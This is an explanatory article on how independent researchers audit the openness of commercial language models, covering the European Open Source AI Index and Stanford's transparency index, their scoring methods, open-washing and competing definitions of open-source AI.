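# Auditing AI from outside: how independent researchers track the openness of commercial language models

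## What is an outside audit of a language model's openness?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The companies that build these models and sell access to them mostly decide for themselves how much to tell the public about what went into them. An outside audit of openness is an attempt by people with no special access to a company to establish what it has released and disclosed. The auditors check whether anyone can obtain the training data, the code and the finished model, what the licence permits, and what the company has put in writing about the rest. They are mostly academics and work mainly from papers, licences, code repositories and policies, so they are auditing documents rather than testing how the model behaves.

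Two outside audits of openness have run since 2023. The European Open Source AI Index, which began as Opening Up ChatGPT, is a free public database in which a small team at Radboud University in the Netherlands records how open each part of a generative AI model is. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores major AI companies roughly once a year on 100 questions about what they disclose.

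An outside audit of a language model's openness is an audit only in a loose sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "auditing" for investigations with deep access to a company's non-public information, and calls any looser effort to determine a system's properties an assessment. The founders of the Radboud index nonetheless call their method an auditing procedure. This wider usage does little harm as long as readers remember that no company gave the researchers access to its internal files.

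### How a company makes and sells a model

Building a language model starts with collecting data. A developer crawls the web, downloads existing datasets, licenses text from publishers, reuses its customers' conversations, pays people to write examples, and generates synthetic text with other models. It then filters the text. Developers rarely publish the dataset itself, but they can name its main sources, give its size and mix of languages, or tell website owners how to keep their crawlers out. They can also withhold all of these details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as a motive for doing so.

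The next stage is base training, which produces a base model. The model starts as a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program gradually changes them to improve the model's predictions of the next piece of text. For this stage, the developer can publish or withhold the architecture (how the numbers fit together), the training code, the type and quantity of hardware, the energy use and the cost. IBM, for example, put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pre-training run. Outsiders would struggle to estimate a figure like that themselves.

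A base model continues text well but follows requests badly, so the developer trains it further on examples of instructions and conversations. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, the developer uses their judgements to build a reward function, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that the function scores highly. Much of a chatbot's fluency comes from this stage, which also takes a good deal of human labour that outsiders rarely see. A company can release the examples and the judgements, or at least say what instructions the workers received and what it paid them. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) found that even among projects that called themselves open, at most half shared this data.

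The company then releases the model in one of two ways. It can post the weights for download, which lets anyone with the hardware run the model, alter it and keep a copy indefinitely. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access through an API, a service to which customers' programs send requests. With an API, the company can see the traffic, change the model and switch it off. Either way, the company also decides whether to disclose the terms of use, a log of changes, statistics on who uses the model and for what, and the results of its own tests. Those results are less informative if readers don't know how much the test questions overlap with the training data, since the model may have already seen the answers. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 Stanford index disclosed this overlap.

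### Open, transparent, open-weight, open source

The difference between openness and transparency matters for these audits, though many people use "open" and "transparent" interchangeably. Openness is how far outsiders can inspect, use and change the model's parts, while transparency is how much the developer tells the public about the model and its own practices, whether or not it releases any part. Wan and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, with public access to the weights as the minimum for openness, and their scores include clear cases of one quality without the other.

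Writer, which sells models to businesses, offers its Palmyra X5 only through an API, so outsiders can't download it. The company still scored 72 out of 100 on the index, second only to IBM, because it disclosed, among other things, the computing power and energy used in training and a cost of roughly $7–8 million. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all post the weights of their flagship models but finished in the bottom half. Anyone can run DeepSeek-R1 at home, but DeepSeek earned no points for information about how people use the model or how the company monitors it after release. It also disclosed the size of its training data but not the mix of languages. On average, the five open-weight developers still outscored the eight others, though IBM's score of 95 raised their average considerably.

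An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. "Open source" is an older and more demanding term from software. A program is open source if its source code is available under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition. This was enough for ordinary software, because anyone with the source code can read how the program works, change it and rebuild it. Someone with a model's weights can modify the model by training it further, but can't tell from reading them which texts it was trained on or what the paid annotators preferred.

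A company can put an open licence on a model's weights, keep everything else to itself, and advertise the result as open source. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) call this open-washing, which means taking credit for openness while withholding critical information about training and tuning. They compare it with fair trade coffee, a grassroots standard that multinationals adopted and, they argue, diluted. Their main example is Meta, which called Llama 2 and Llama 3 open source when it announced them. The European Open Source AI Index compares Llama with OLMo, a model from the research laboratory AllenAI that is also labelled open source but whose makers have released far more than the weights.

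A model's licence can also mislead because the model may include material from other models that carries its own restrictions. The makers of the Baize dataset produced it by having ChatGPT converse with itself, and they released it for research only. Liesenfeld and colleagues found that the Falcon models included Baize material even though their developer promoted them for commercial use. A customer who read only Falcon's licence would have missed the conflict.

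The Open Source Initiative has since written an Open Source AI Definition, which, as *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) notes, also covers components such as training code and descriptions of the data. But OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved and says the definition has failed to gain support, with usage drifting towards "open weight". OpenUK thinks that measuring a model component by component, as Radboud and Stanford do, is probably better. That seems right, because a yes-or-no label would put Llama and OLMo in either the same category or opposite ones, and in both cases it wouldn't show a prospective user which parts are missing.

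Model cards and datasheets come up constantly in these audits. A model card is a structured document in which a developer describes a model's design, intended uses, test results and limits. (Companies also publish "system cards", which are supposed to cover the whole product around the model, but Brundage and colleagues note that in practice the two overlap.) A datasheet describes who collected a dataset, how they collected it, and what they did to it afterwards. Both formats came out of research, and in 2023 the Radboud team observed that companies were slower than scientists to adopt them. Wan and colleagues found that many companies publish a model card or technical report that leaves out basic facts such as the model's size.

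### The ladder of access

What an auditor can find out depends on their level of access. The lowest level is public documents, followed by queries through an API, then downloadable weights, and the highest is privileged access inside the company.

Document audits require the least access, and anyone with a web browser can do one. They are the right tool for questions about releases and disclosures, such as whether the company has released its training data, whether the licence allows commercial use, and whether the company reported safety tests when it launched the model. The public record answers these questions directly, but it rarely establishes whether the disclosures are true or complete. If a developer writes that it removed personal information from its data, a reader can't tell from that statement alone whether it did. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information seldom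 reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

An auditor can use an API to test how a system behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or invents references. Specialists call this black-box access, because the auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor of an AI system should have at least this much access, since queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system and are easy to repeat. However, they reveal very little about why a system behaves as it does. If a model performs badly in Welsh, the outputs alone won't show whether the developer left Welsh out of the training data or made the model's Welsh worse during tuning.

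Researchers who have a model's weights can do more. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) lists stronger attacks on the model's safeguards, closer study of its internal workings, and further training to see what behaviour emerges. Downloaded weights also don't change, so a second team can run the same experiment on the same model years later.

Auditors with privileged access can examine training records, unreleased test results and models that only employees use, and they can interview staff. Only auditors with this access can check whether a company followed its own safety policy, but it makes them partly dependent on the company. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more of this kind of auditing, acknowledge that developers now grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also acknowledge that developers can influence the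 timing, scope and publication of the findings. An auditor who relies on public documents has weaker evidence but doesn't need anyone's permission to publish it.

Levels of access do not quite form a ladder, because a higher level does not always include the ones below it. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can examine all its weights but still not know some things about how it was made. Writer has published that kind of information about a model whose weights outsiders cannot examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* treats a model's inner workings and the information surrounding it (code, data, documentation, internal findings) as two separate kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) combines them in its proposed levels, which run from black-box queries with minimal information to full model access with comprehensive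 information. That combination is sensible for an auditor negotiating with a company, but outsiders without an agreement have to work with whatever access and information the company has made public.

### Why the records began in 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post and no technical documentation. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long technical report. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives detailed results on bar exams, biology olympiads and sommelier tests, but almost no information about how the company built the model. OpenAI named the two broad stages, pre-training on public and licensed data followed by RLHF, but declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it was committed to independent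 auditing and promised further details to selected third parties, so in effect it was offering some access to a chosen few while withholding basic information from the public.

Liesenfeld and colleagues called OpenAI's appeal to safety a pretext. Whatever OpenAI's motives, researchers were starting to build on systems they could learn almost nothing about.

They saw a practical example the same month. Codex was an OpenAI model for writing program code, which the company had offered through its API since 2021 as a free, limited beta. On Monday 20 March, OpenAI told users that it would end support that Thursday. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 96 preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. The Radboud team used a different search and found at least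 100 affected papers. Both counts are rough, because they miss unfinished and unlisted work and may include papers that mention Codex without depending on it.

The newsletter explained that a replacement model would not be adequate because small changes in a model can produce large changes in results. If a second team repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5, the substitute that OpenAI recommended, and gets a different result, the team cannot tell without Codex whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differ.

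OpenAI partly relented. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). A spokesman told the publication that Codex had only ever been a limited beta. Both points are fair, and the Radboud paper mentions only the beta. But researchers now had to apply for temporary access and OpenAI chose whom to admit, so reproducing papers that relied on Codex required the company's approval.

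Notice periods have since improved. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though it may retire preview versions with about two weeks' notice. Outside researchers still depend on the company to keep its models available. OpenAI will shut down o3, which the Stanford team used to score the company in the 2025 index, on 11 December 2026, about a year after that index appeared.

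The Radboud researchers, who are linguists and language technologists, responded by looking for alternatives they could responsibly use in research and teaching. By June 2023 they had found 15 text generators advertised as open and had put up a public table of how open each one was, with ChatGPT for comparison. In Radboud University's announcement, *'Open' alternatives to ChatGPT are on the rise*, they presented their paper mainly as a call to track openness systematically, since new models were appearing every month. The Stanford team followed in October with scores for ten companies. Its society lead, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that the team did this because the companies were becoming less transparent. Unlike the Stanford team, which set out to measure what companies disclose, the Radboud researchers set out to measure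 models, so they first had to decide which parts of a model to count.

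## How is openness divided into parts and scored?

The Radboud researchers' 2023 list had 13 entries, which they call features. A feature is one thing that a developer could release or write down, such as the training code or a datasheet, and the auditors mark it open, partial or closed. By 2024 the list had grown to 14 features, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse published a written rule for every mark. The 2024 version is a good place to learn the method because readers can check the marks against the rules, though the two don't always match.

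The features fall into three areas. Availability covers five features: the code that processes the data and trains the model, the base model's training data, the base model's weights, the instruction-tuning data, and the tuned model's weights. Documentation covers six: explanations of the code, a description of the architecture (including hardware and energy use), a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet. Access and licensing covers three: an installable software package, an API, and the licence.

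The auditors mark base training and instruction tuning separately because different teams often do them. AllenAI, for example, made one of its Tülu models by tuning Meta's Llama 2. It published the tuning data but couldn't publish Meta's data for the base model, so the auditors marked Tülu's tuning data as open and its base training data as closed.

These are the 2024 rules for seven of the features:

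| Feature | Open | Partial | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | All source code for data processing and training is available | Some of it is | None of it is |
| Base training data | All of it is open for inspection | Some of it is | None of it is |
| Base weights | The developer shares the weights, and the training procedure is fully open for inspection | Either one is incomplete | Neither is available |
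| Peer-reviewed paper | Covers data, training and tuning | Covers parts of the system | No such paper |
| Datasheet | Comprehensive on how the developer collected and curated the data | Partial | No datasheet |
| API | Unrestricted access | Commercial or restricted access | No API |
| Licence | An approved open-source or responsible-AI licence covers the whole system | It covers part of the system | Unclear, or some other licence |

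A developer who shares one of forty training datasets falls in the same middle column as one who shares thirty-nine. Finer grades would separate the two, but the auditors would then have to defend many more borderline calls, and developers often don't say how many datasets they used.

### How the rules have changed

The licence rule has changed the most. In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues gave the open mark only to systems fully covered by a true open-source licence, one that allows use for any purpose. The 2024 rule also accepted responsible-AI licences (RAIL), which let people download and modify a model but forbid some harmful uses. BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the Bloom models, wrote one to promote responsible use as well as open access. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse thought ordinary open-source licences might suit systems with minimal risk and RAIL might suit everything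 else.

The current rule, in the readme of the European Open Source AI Index's *main-database*, no longer counts RAIL licences as open and is stricter than the 2023 rule. It requires licences approved by the Open Source Initiative for the data sources and the training code as well as the model. On a literal reading, a system released entirely under RAIL would have gone from partial to open to closed in about two years with no change to its licence.

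The data rule, by contrast, has become looser. In 2024 the open mark required all the training data to be open for inspection. The current rule asks for data *sources* that are "open for inspection or shared", and Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* how the index's staff apply it. A developer can publish a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset, and any one of the four is enough. A list of sources helps a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books, but it won't let a laboratory retrain the model. Blankvoort acknowledges this difference and advises anyone who relies on an "open-data" model to check that the data is open enough for their purpose.

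The looser wording partly reflects what developers actually share. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admitted in 2024 that even the most open models in their survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, so a strict reading of the old rule would have left almost no models in the open column. For the index, Blankvoort still expects disclosure of every dataset along the chain when a developer builds on a model that someone else has already tuned.

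The European Open Source AI Index has given different counts of its features. It announced 15 when it launched in February 2025. Its database has rules for 14, and by August 2026 the list on its front page was down to 12, without the package and the API. Unlike the other features, those two have more to do with convenience than with whether anyone can inspect the model. Music researchers adapted the framework for their own field, and according to the index, the specialists they surveyed similarly considered code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a package.

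### BloomZ and Llama 2, feature by feature

To show the method at work, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compared two models whose makers both called them open source. BloomZ is the instruction-tuned version of Bloom, which BigScience trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Llama 2 is the model that Meta released in 2023. These are their marks in the project's 2024 table, with the main reason for each:

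| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Open: code for training, tuning and running | Closed: scripts for running only |
| Base training data | Open: detailed documentation | Closed: "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" |
| Base weights | Open: free download | Partial: consent form first |
| Tuning data | Open: a public collection of prompts, xP3 | Closed: over a million human comparisons, unpublished |
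| Tuned weights | Partial | Partial: access request first |
| Licence | Partial: open-source for the code, RAIL for the weights | Closed: Meta's own licence |
| Code documentation | Open: thorough and maintained | Closed: no source code to document |
| Architecture | Open: several papers and a repository | Partial: a sketch across a preprint and company pages |
| Preprint | Open: covers base and tuned models | Partial: nothing specific on datasets |
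| Peer-reviewed paper | Open: covers the tuning, among other things | Closed: none found |
| Model card | Open: detailed, with links to the rest | Partial: the bare minimum |
| Datasheet | Open | Closed |
| Package | Closed | Closed |
| API | Open: free public service | Partial: sign-up form first |

The researchers total the marks by counting open as 1, partial as 0.5 and closed as 0. BloomZ has eleven open marks, two partial and one closed, so it scores 11 + (2 × 0.5) = 12 out of 14. Llama 2 has no open marks, six partial and eight closed, so it scores 6 × 0.5 = 3. ChatGPT scores 0.5.

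According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 2* entry, Meta's preprint describes pre-training, learning from human feedback and safety measures in considerable detail. Meta lost these points because it disclosed nothing specific about the data. The framework scores information about data under the two data features, the datasheet and parts of the rules for papers, so a company that withholds only this information can lose points on several rows. Readers of the total score should know this, whether they consider it double counting or a fair reflection of how much depends on data.

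BloomZ's two partial marks are harder to explain. The European Open Source AI Index's *BLOOMZ* entry records Apache 2.0, an open-source licence, for the code and RAIL for the model. The 2024 rule accepts both, so that combination should have earned the open mark. The half-mark looks like a leftover from 2023, when RAIL didn't qualify. The paper also describes the tuned weights as openly available, while the table marks them partial. If both marks were changed to open, BloomZ would have 13 points and would overtake OLMo, which led the table with 12.5. No similar correction would bring Llama 2 close to them. A difference of nine points is meaningful in this table, though differences of a point or less probably aren't.

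Both licences forbid harmful uses, but only BigScience's counted in 2024. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point to what each requires of people who publish the model's output. BigScience's licence makes users say clearly that a machine wrote the text, while Meta's only stops them from claiming that a human did, so they can say nothing. That difference is real but fairly narrow to justify a whole mark, and Meta's commercial terms seem a better reason. *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM free for commercial use* (2023) reported that the licence also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other AI models and from putting it in applications with more than 700 million monthly users, conditions that have little to do with preventing harm.

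### What happens when training data counts three times

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weight all features equally for simplicity, but suggest that someone who needs to know exactly what went into a model could give the data features more weight. The weighted score is the sum of each mark times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. If the two data features (base training and tuning) count three times and the other twelve count once, the maximum total before dividing rises from 14 to 18.

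| Model | Equal weights | Data counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 12.5 of 14 (89%) | 16.5 of 18 (92%) |
| BloomZ | 12 of 14 (86%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Open Assistant | 9.5 of 14 (68%) | 13.5 of 18 (75%) |
| OpenChat | 9.5 of 14 (68%) | 9.5 of 18 (53%) |
| Llama 2 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

BloomZ gains four points because both its data marks are open, and Llama 2 gains none because both are closed. The gap between them widens from 64 to 72 percentage points, but their order stays the same. The weighting does change the order in the upper middle of the table. Under equal weights, OpenChat and Open Assistant are in a three-way tie for fourth place, even though both of Open Assistant's datasets are open and neither of OpenChat's is. OpenChat made up the difference partly with a peer-reviewed paper and open weights for its tuned model. When data counts three times, OpenChat drops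 to joint twelfth and is overtaken by several models, including minChatGPT, a small project built on GPT-2.

A model can come fourth out of more than 40 in an openness ranking while its training data remains undisclosed. A business that wants to run a model on its own machines may care about the weights and the licence and very little about the data. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, describes several groups with different needs. Researchers need code, data and weights to reproduce results, while musicians and artists mostly want to know whose work the developer used and whether the developer had the rights. No single weighting of the criteria will suit all of them, which is a good reason to publish the mark for each criterion and let readers choose their own weighting.

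Weighting data more heavily also makes the result depend more on what an open data mark means. Under the 2024 rule, it was supposed to mean that outsiders could inspect all the data. Under the current rule, it may mean a list of sources, which would earn a great deal of credit if data counted three times.

### Why the marks come in parts and degrees

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe openness as *composite*, because a language model consists of several things that a developer can release separately, and *gradient*, because each of those things can be more or less open. Weights, for example, may be free to download but only after a consent form. The launch post for the European Open Source AI Index compares openness to press freedom, which also has several dimensions, unlike temperature, which has one. Two countries with the same press-freedom score might have quite different problems, and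 likewise Open Assistant and OpenChat have the same total openness score for different reasons.

The paper makes a practical argument that summarizing the marks loses information, and shows the same set of marks in five ways to illustrate it. The first is the full grid, with 14 marks for every model. The second is the total score. The third groups the scores into bands, like the letters on European energy labels. The fourth splits the models into open and closed, and the fifth uses only one feature.

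Each simplification of the totals above loses information. Dividing the 14 points evenly into seven bands from A to G puts Llama 2 in F and BloomZ, with exactly 12 points, at the bottom of A. Losing half a point on one disputed mark would move BloomZ to B. A split at the halfway point classifies BloomZ as open and Llama 2 as closed, which seems right, but three models in the 2024 table have exactly 7 points, so someone has to decide how to classify them. Judging by a single feature loses the most information. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that almost half the text generators look open if only the weights count, but only a handful do if instruction tuning is the test.

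Scores and bands can still be useful. People choosing between 40 models can't study 560 marks, and an energy label is helpful even though it hides the engineering. The researchers themselves give a total and rank their table by it. They argue that anyone who reduces the marks to a score or band makes choices, and that those choices should be visible.

### How a single feature invites open-washing

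Open-washing is easiest when one feature is enough for a model to count as open, because a company can provide that feature and withhold the rest. The licence is the obvious choice, because it is easy to attach.

In the 2024 table, Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, scores 4 out of 14. It has an open mark for its licence but closed marks for its code, both datasets, its datasheet and its model card. BloomZ scores 12 but has only a partial mark for its licence. A test based only on the licence would therefore classify Mixtral as open and exclude BloomZ.

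The pattern continued in January 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the tuned weights of Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of a permissive licence. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, the company's public code repository for the model contains no code. Proton, which sells privacy-focused email, had gone further in 2025 by advertising the code of its assistant Lumo as "fully open source". The index judged Lumo the least open of all the assistants billed as open that it had added.

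Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that companies engage in open-washing because it works. They quote headlines from Wired and Fortune that repeated Meta's description of Llama 3 as open source, and say that nearly all mainstream coverage did the same. They also argue that open-washing makes it harder for smaller, more open projects to find funding. That's plausible, but they give no figures for it.

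Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare open source with fair-trade coffee. The sociological study they draw on attributes the damage to fair trade to its standards, which weakened once multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé took part. They fear the same will happen to open source. If a licence becomes the whole standard, companies need only lobby over what counts as a suitable licence.

The comparison with fair-trade coffee is imperfect because a fair-trade label has a certifier behind it, whereas in early 2024 open source AI had no settled definition and nobody to enforce one. If anything, this made the term easier to dilute. The money at stake was also growing, because the EU's AI Act was about to exempt some open-source models from documentation duties.

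A composite score is harder to game than a single feature, but companies can still game it. Writing a model card is much easier than clearing the rights to a training dataset, yet under equal weights both earn one point. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect companies to argue that the easiest features should get the most weight, and they call their drawing of the five reductions both "a manual for lobbyists" and a means to counter them.

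### Definitions and ladders

Other organisations have answered this question differently. Mozilla's *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* sorts the approaches into gradients, scores built from criteria, and yes-or-no definitions. It classes the Radboud work as a criteria-based score and the Open Source Initiative's approach as a yes-or-no definition.

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a consultation that began in 2022. Liesenfeld and colleagues argued for graded openness in the consultation's webinar series, but the Initiative kept a yes-or-no definition. To qualify, a system must let people use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. In Kalra's summary, the developer must release, on approved terms, the weights, the code for training and running the model, and detailed information about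 the training data, including where it came from and how the developer processed it.

The definition is therefore also composite. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* describes a general consensus that the key elements of an AI system are training data, code and parameters. The Radboud team and the Initiative agree that openness has several parts but disagree about whether to report degrees of openness or a yes-or-no verdict.

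People have argued most about the data. The definition asks for information about the training data but, with good reason, doesn't require the data itself. Developers often have no right to republish the text they trained on, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse themselves accept that some datasets need to be examined in private, since scraped collections can contain images of child abuse. But a description is a poor substitute for many purposes. Researchers who can't search the dataset for a particular book or a leaked test question must trust the developer to have mentioned it.

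The Radboud index is now a weak basis for criticising this, because its current rule gives the open mark for any one of Blankvoort's four kinds of disclosure. A bare list of sources is enough. The Initiative requires disclosure of the sources, their provenance and the processing, so its yes-or-no definition is probably stricter on this point.

Governments have since moved towards stricter definitions. EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, a discussion among open-source lawyers, reports that the G7's digital ministers approved a shared vocabulary on 29 May 2026, with contributions from the Initiative. According to a forum post by jomaris, the ministers' text calls a model "weights available" if its licence is proprietary and "open weights" if its licence is open source. The text reserves the term open source AI for models whose developers withhold training data only where publishing it is legally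 or technically impossible.

That vocabulary would at least stop companies from passing off weights as open source. But it would probably put BloomZ in the same "weights available" class as Llama 2, the other model in the worked example, because BloomZ's RAIL licence restricts how people may use it and so isn't an open-source licence. The labels alone wouldn't show readers that the BloomZ team published its code and documented its data, while the Llama 2 team did neither.

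Licences for weights remain awkward in general. Open Future calls the definition conservative and notes that it avoids setting a standard for sharing weights. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, has tried to fill the gap with its Open Model, Data and Weights licence, which is meant to cover those parts of a release together (FOSS Force, *From Brussels to Bengaluru*, 2025).

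The Linux Foundation also backs the Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024. The framework assesses how complete a release is separately from how open each component's licence is, whereas the Radboud total combines the two. A developer might publish every component under restrictive terms, or only the weights under a generous licence.

The framework then ranks models in three classes, and each class includes the requirements of the one below. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training and testing, and Open Science adds the training data and a research paper. In the Radboud total, OpenChat's peer-reviewed paper could compensate for missing data, but it couldn't lift the model into the top class here. A single missing component can therefore keep an otherwise generous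 release in a lower class, and the class alone doesn't show which component is missing.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and ranks models, launched an openness index because people so often call a model open merely for having downloadable weights. Its *Openness Index Methodology* scores each component from 0 to 3. For training code, the levels in its *Openness Index V1.0* run from no code, through openly available frameworks, to a full training pipeline or guide, and the top score requires terms that allow commercial use. The extra level separates cases that Radboud groups together as "partial". The commercial-use requirement also reflects a view about what openness is for, since a university laboratory might not care whether it can sell what it builds.

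### The case for a yes or no

The best argument for a definition is that some decisions have only two outcomes. A regulator has to decide whether an exemption applies, and a procurement officer has to accept or reject a bid. A score of 9.5 out of 14 doesn't settle either decision. Developers also need to know before a release whether it will qualify as open, and they can't work that out from a total that depends on somebody's choice of weights. Open-source software benefited from a clear rule of this kind for decades. The Living Library still puts the licence first, as the layer that determines whether something is open source, while acknowledging that the definition for AI remains under discussion.

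European policy is making it more important to score openness clearly. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission published an Open Source Strategy that puts open source at the centre of its plans (Muto, 2026, *The EU Open Source Policy*). The strategy isn't binding, but OpenUK (2026) argues that a preference for open source would gain real force through the revision of the EU's procurement directive. If public buyers do have to favour open source, somebody will need to decide whether a given model qualifies, and companies whose models narrowly fail will want a written rule.

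In *AI Openness* (2025), the OECD takes the other side of the argument among policymakers, saying that "open source" is a software term that doesn't fully capture the ways AI can be open. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say regulators could use their marks to set a cutoff, but they object to one that depends on the licence alone, because that gives lobbyists a single point to target.

If a regulator does want a cutoff, a minimum for each essential part would work better than a minimum total. With a threshold of, say, 9 points out of 14, OpenChat would qualify despite disclosing nothing about its data. Requiring usable weights, training code, a proper account of the data and a suitable licence would exclude it, and would still give the procurement officer a yes or a no. The Open Source Initiative's definition takes a similar form, whatever the merits of its data clause. The full set of marks would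 remain useful as evidence for the verdict and as a guide for buyers whose needs differ from the legal requirements.

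## How does a continuously updated public index of models work?

A model's openness marks can go out of date because its developer may later publish a promised paper, change the licence, take down a dataset or replace the model. The Radboud team therefore keeps its marks in a public database that it can correct at any time, and generates the pages of the European Open Source AI Index from it. An index like this can be more up to date than a published paper, but only if someone keeps checking the entries.

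### Which models get in

A model qualifies for the European Open Source AI Index if its maker calls it "open" or "open source", or markets it that way through official channels. Under the description of a copy the index saved in May 2025, models also qualify if their makers are so clearly part of the open-source world that they hardly need to call them open. Models are also supposed to be instruction-tuned, though the list includes BERT, which Google released in 2018, long before ChatGPT.

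The index covers models whose makers describe them as open. This suits a project that exists to check such claims, but it also affects which models are ranked. Anthropic and Google don't market Claude and Gemini as open, so the index leaves them out. In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse listed ChatGPT below the text generators and DALL-E below the image generators as closed reference points, but the current list has neither. The model in last place is therefore the least open of those described as open by their makers, but not necessarily the least open product on the market.

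The team finds models to add through readers' suggestions, chatbot leaderboards, the catalogue of Ollama (a program for running models at home) and the most-liked models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Once the index includes one of a developer's models, the team follows that developer's Hugging Face page for new ones.

The European Open Source AI Index leaves out many open models. In a June 2025 guide for the index, Blankvoort explains that the team usually excludes models that mainly demonstrate a new tuning dataset, adaptations of an existing model to different hardware, and "merges" that combine two existing models. The team hasn't applied these exclusions very strictly. Blankvoort lists the Airoboros models and those that the chipmaker AMD trained on its own hardware among the omissions, but Airoboros and AMD's Instella both appear in the index.

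### How a judgement enters the database

The database is a collection of text files on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, with one file for each model. For every feature, the file contains a mark, a link to the evidence and a short note explaining the mark. A typical note, on the German model Teuken, criticizes the developers for adapting their training code from another project without updating its documentation, and cites OLMo's documentation as a good example.

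Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to the European Open Source AI Index. The simplest way is to open an issue, a public message asking the team to add a model or fix a mistake. People who want to do the research themselves can send a pull request, a proposed edit to the files. The index's *Contribution Guidelines* require them to cover every feature and support their marks with links to sources. A maintainer reads the proposal, may ask for changes, and then merges it into the database.

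The links mostly lead to the developer's own model cards, preprints and code, so a reader who doubts a mark can check the document the auditor used. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse saw this as an advantage over the Stanford index, which they criticised in 2024 for not letting outsiders contest individual data points.

Few outsiders contribute to the European Open Source AI Index. By early September 2025, nine people, about half of whom belonged to the team, had opened 40 issues in its GitHub repository. Everyone listed as sending pull requests was a team member. Pull requests took three days to close on average, while issues took about two months. GitHub had also recorded 326 pushes (uploads of changes) but only nine pull requests, so the team probably made most of its edits directly. The team describes the index as community-driven, but so far it looks more like a small team's research database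 to which the public can suggest changes.

### From 15 systems to 123

The project launched as Opening Up ChatGPT in July 2023 with 15 text generators. By the time of the 2024 paper, it covered 40 text generators and six image generators. The researchers assessed image generators on somewhat different features, partly because these models generally have no instruction tuning. They looked instead at whether developers documented their use of watermarks and prompt filtering. A developer that filtered prompts could still earn the open mark by explaining how, but one that didn't disclose whether it used watermarks lost credit.

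The old table stopped at 45 text generators plus ChatGPT. It is still online, with a notice that the European Open Source AI Index has superseded it. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the new site on 24 February 2025, explaining that many people want specific guidance rather than an enormous table. Readers can compare models side by side, filter them by type, release date, base model and individual openness features, and download the scores as a spreadsheet. The team also writes guides, including one on choosing language models for teaching.

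In April 2025, the European Open Source AI Index added three performance classes. "Latest" is for cutting-edge models, "Full" for good general-purpose ones, and "Limited" for specialised or older ones. Openness alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, since a very open model from 2023 may not be useful for the job. The classes let users search for a model that is both open and capable enough, without following every new benchmark.

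In the version of 27 August 2026, the default list of the European Open Source AI Index has 123 entries, most of them text models. YuLan, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, comes first, followed by Apertus (from the Swiss AI Initiative), BloomZ, OLMo and SmolLM. Hugging Face, which makes SmolLM, is the only company in the top five. Baichuan, Cohere's Command A and xAI's Grok 2 are at the bottom, with Proton's Lumo last.

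Some large companies have models in very different parts of the list. Meta has a speech recognition model in 16th place and a small language model in 17th, while Llama 3 is 117th. A single score for Meta would hide these differences. IBM's Granite is only 71st, although IBM came first in Stanford's 2025 index, which measures what companies disclose.

A model's exact rank means little, however, because many models seem to be tied. The 12 entries from XVERSE in 90th place to BitNet in 101st are in reverse alphabetical order, which is presumably how the website sorts models with equal scores.

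### Links that stop working

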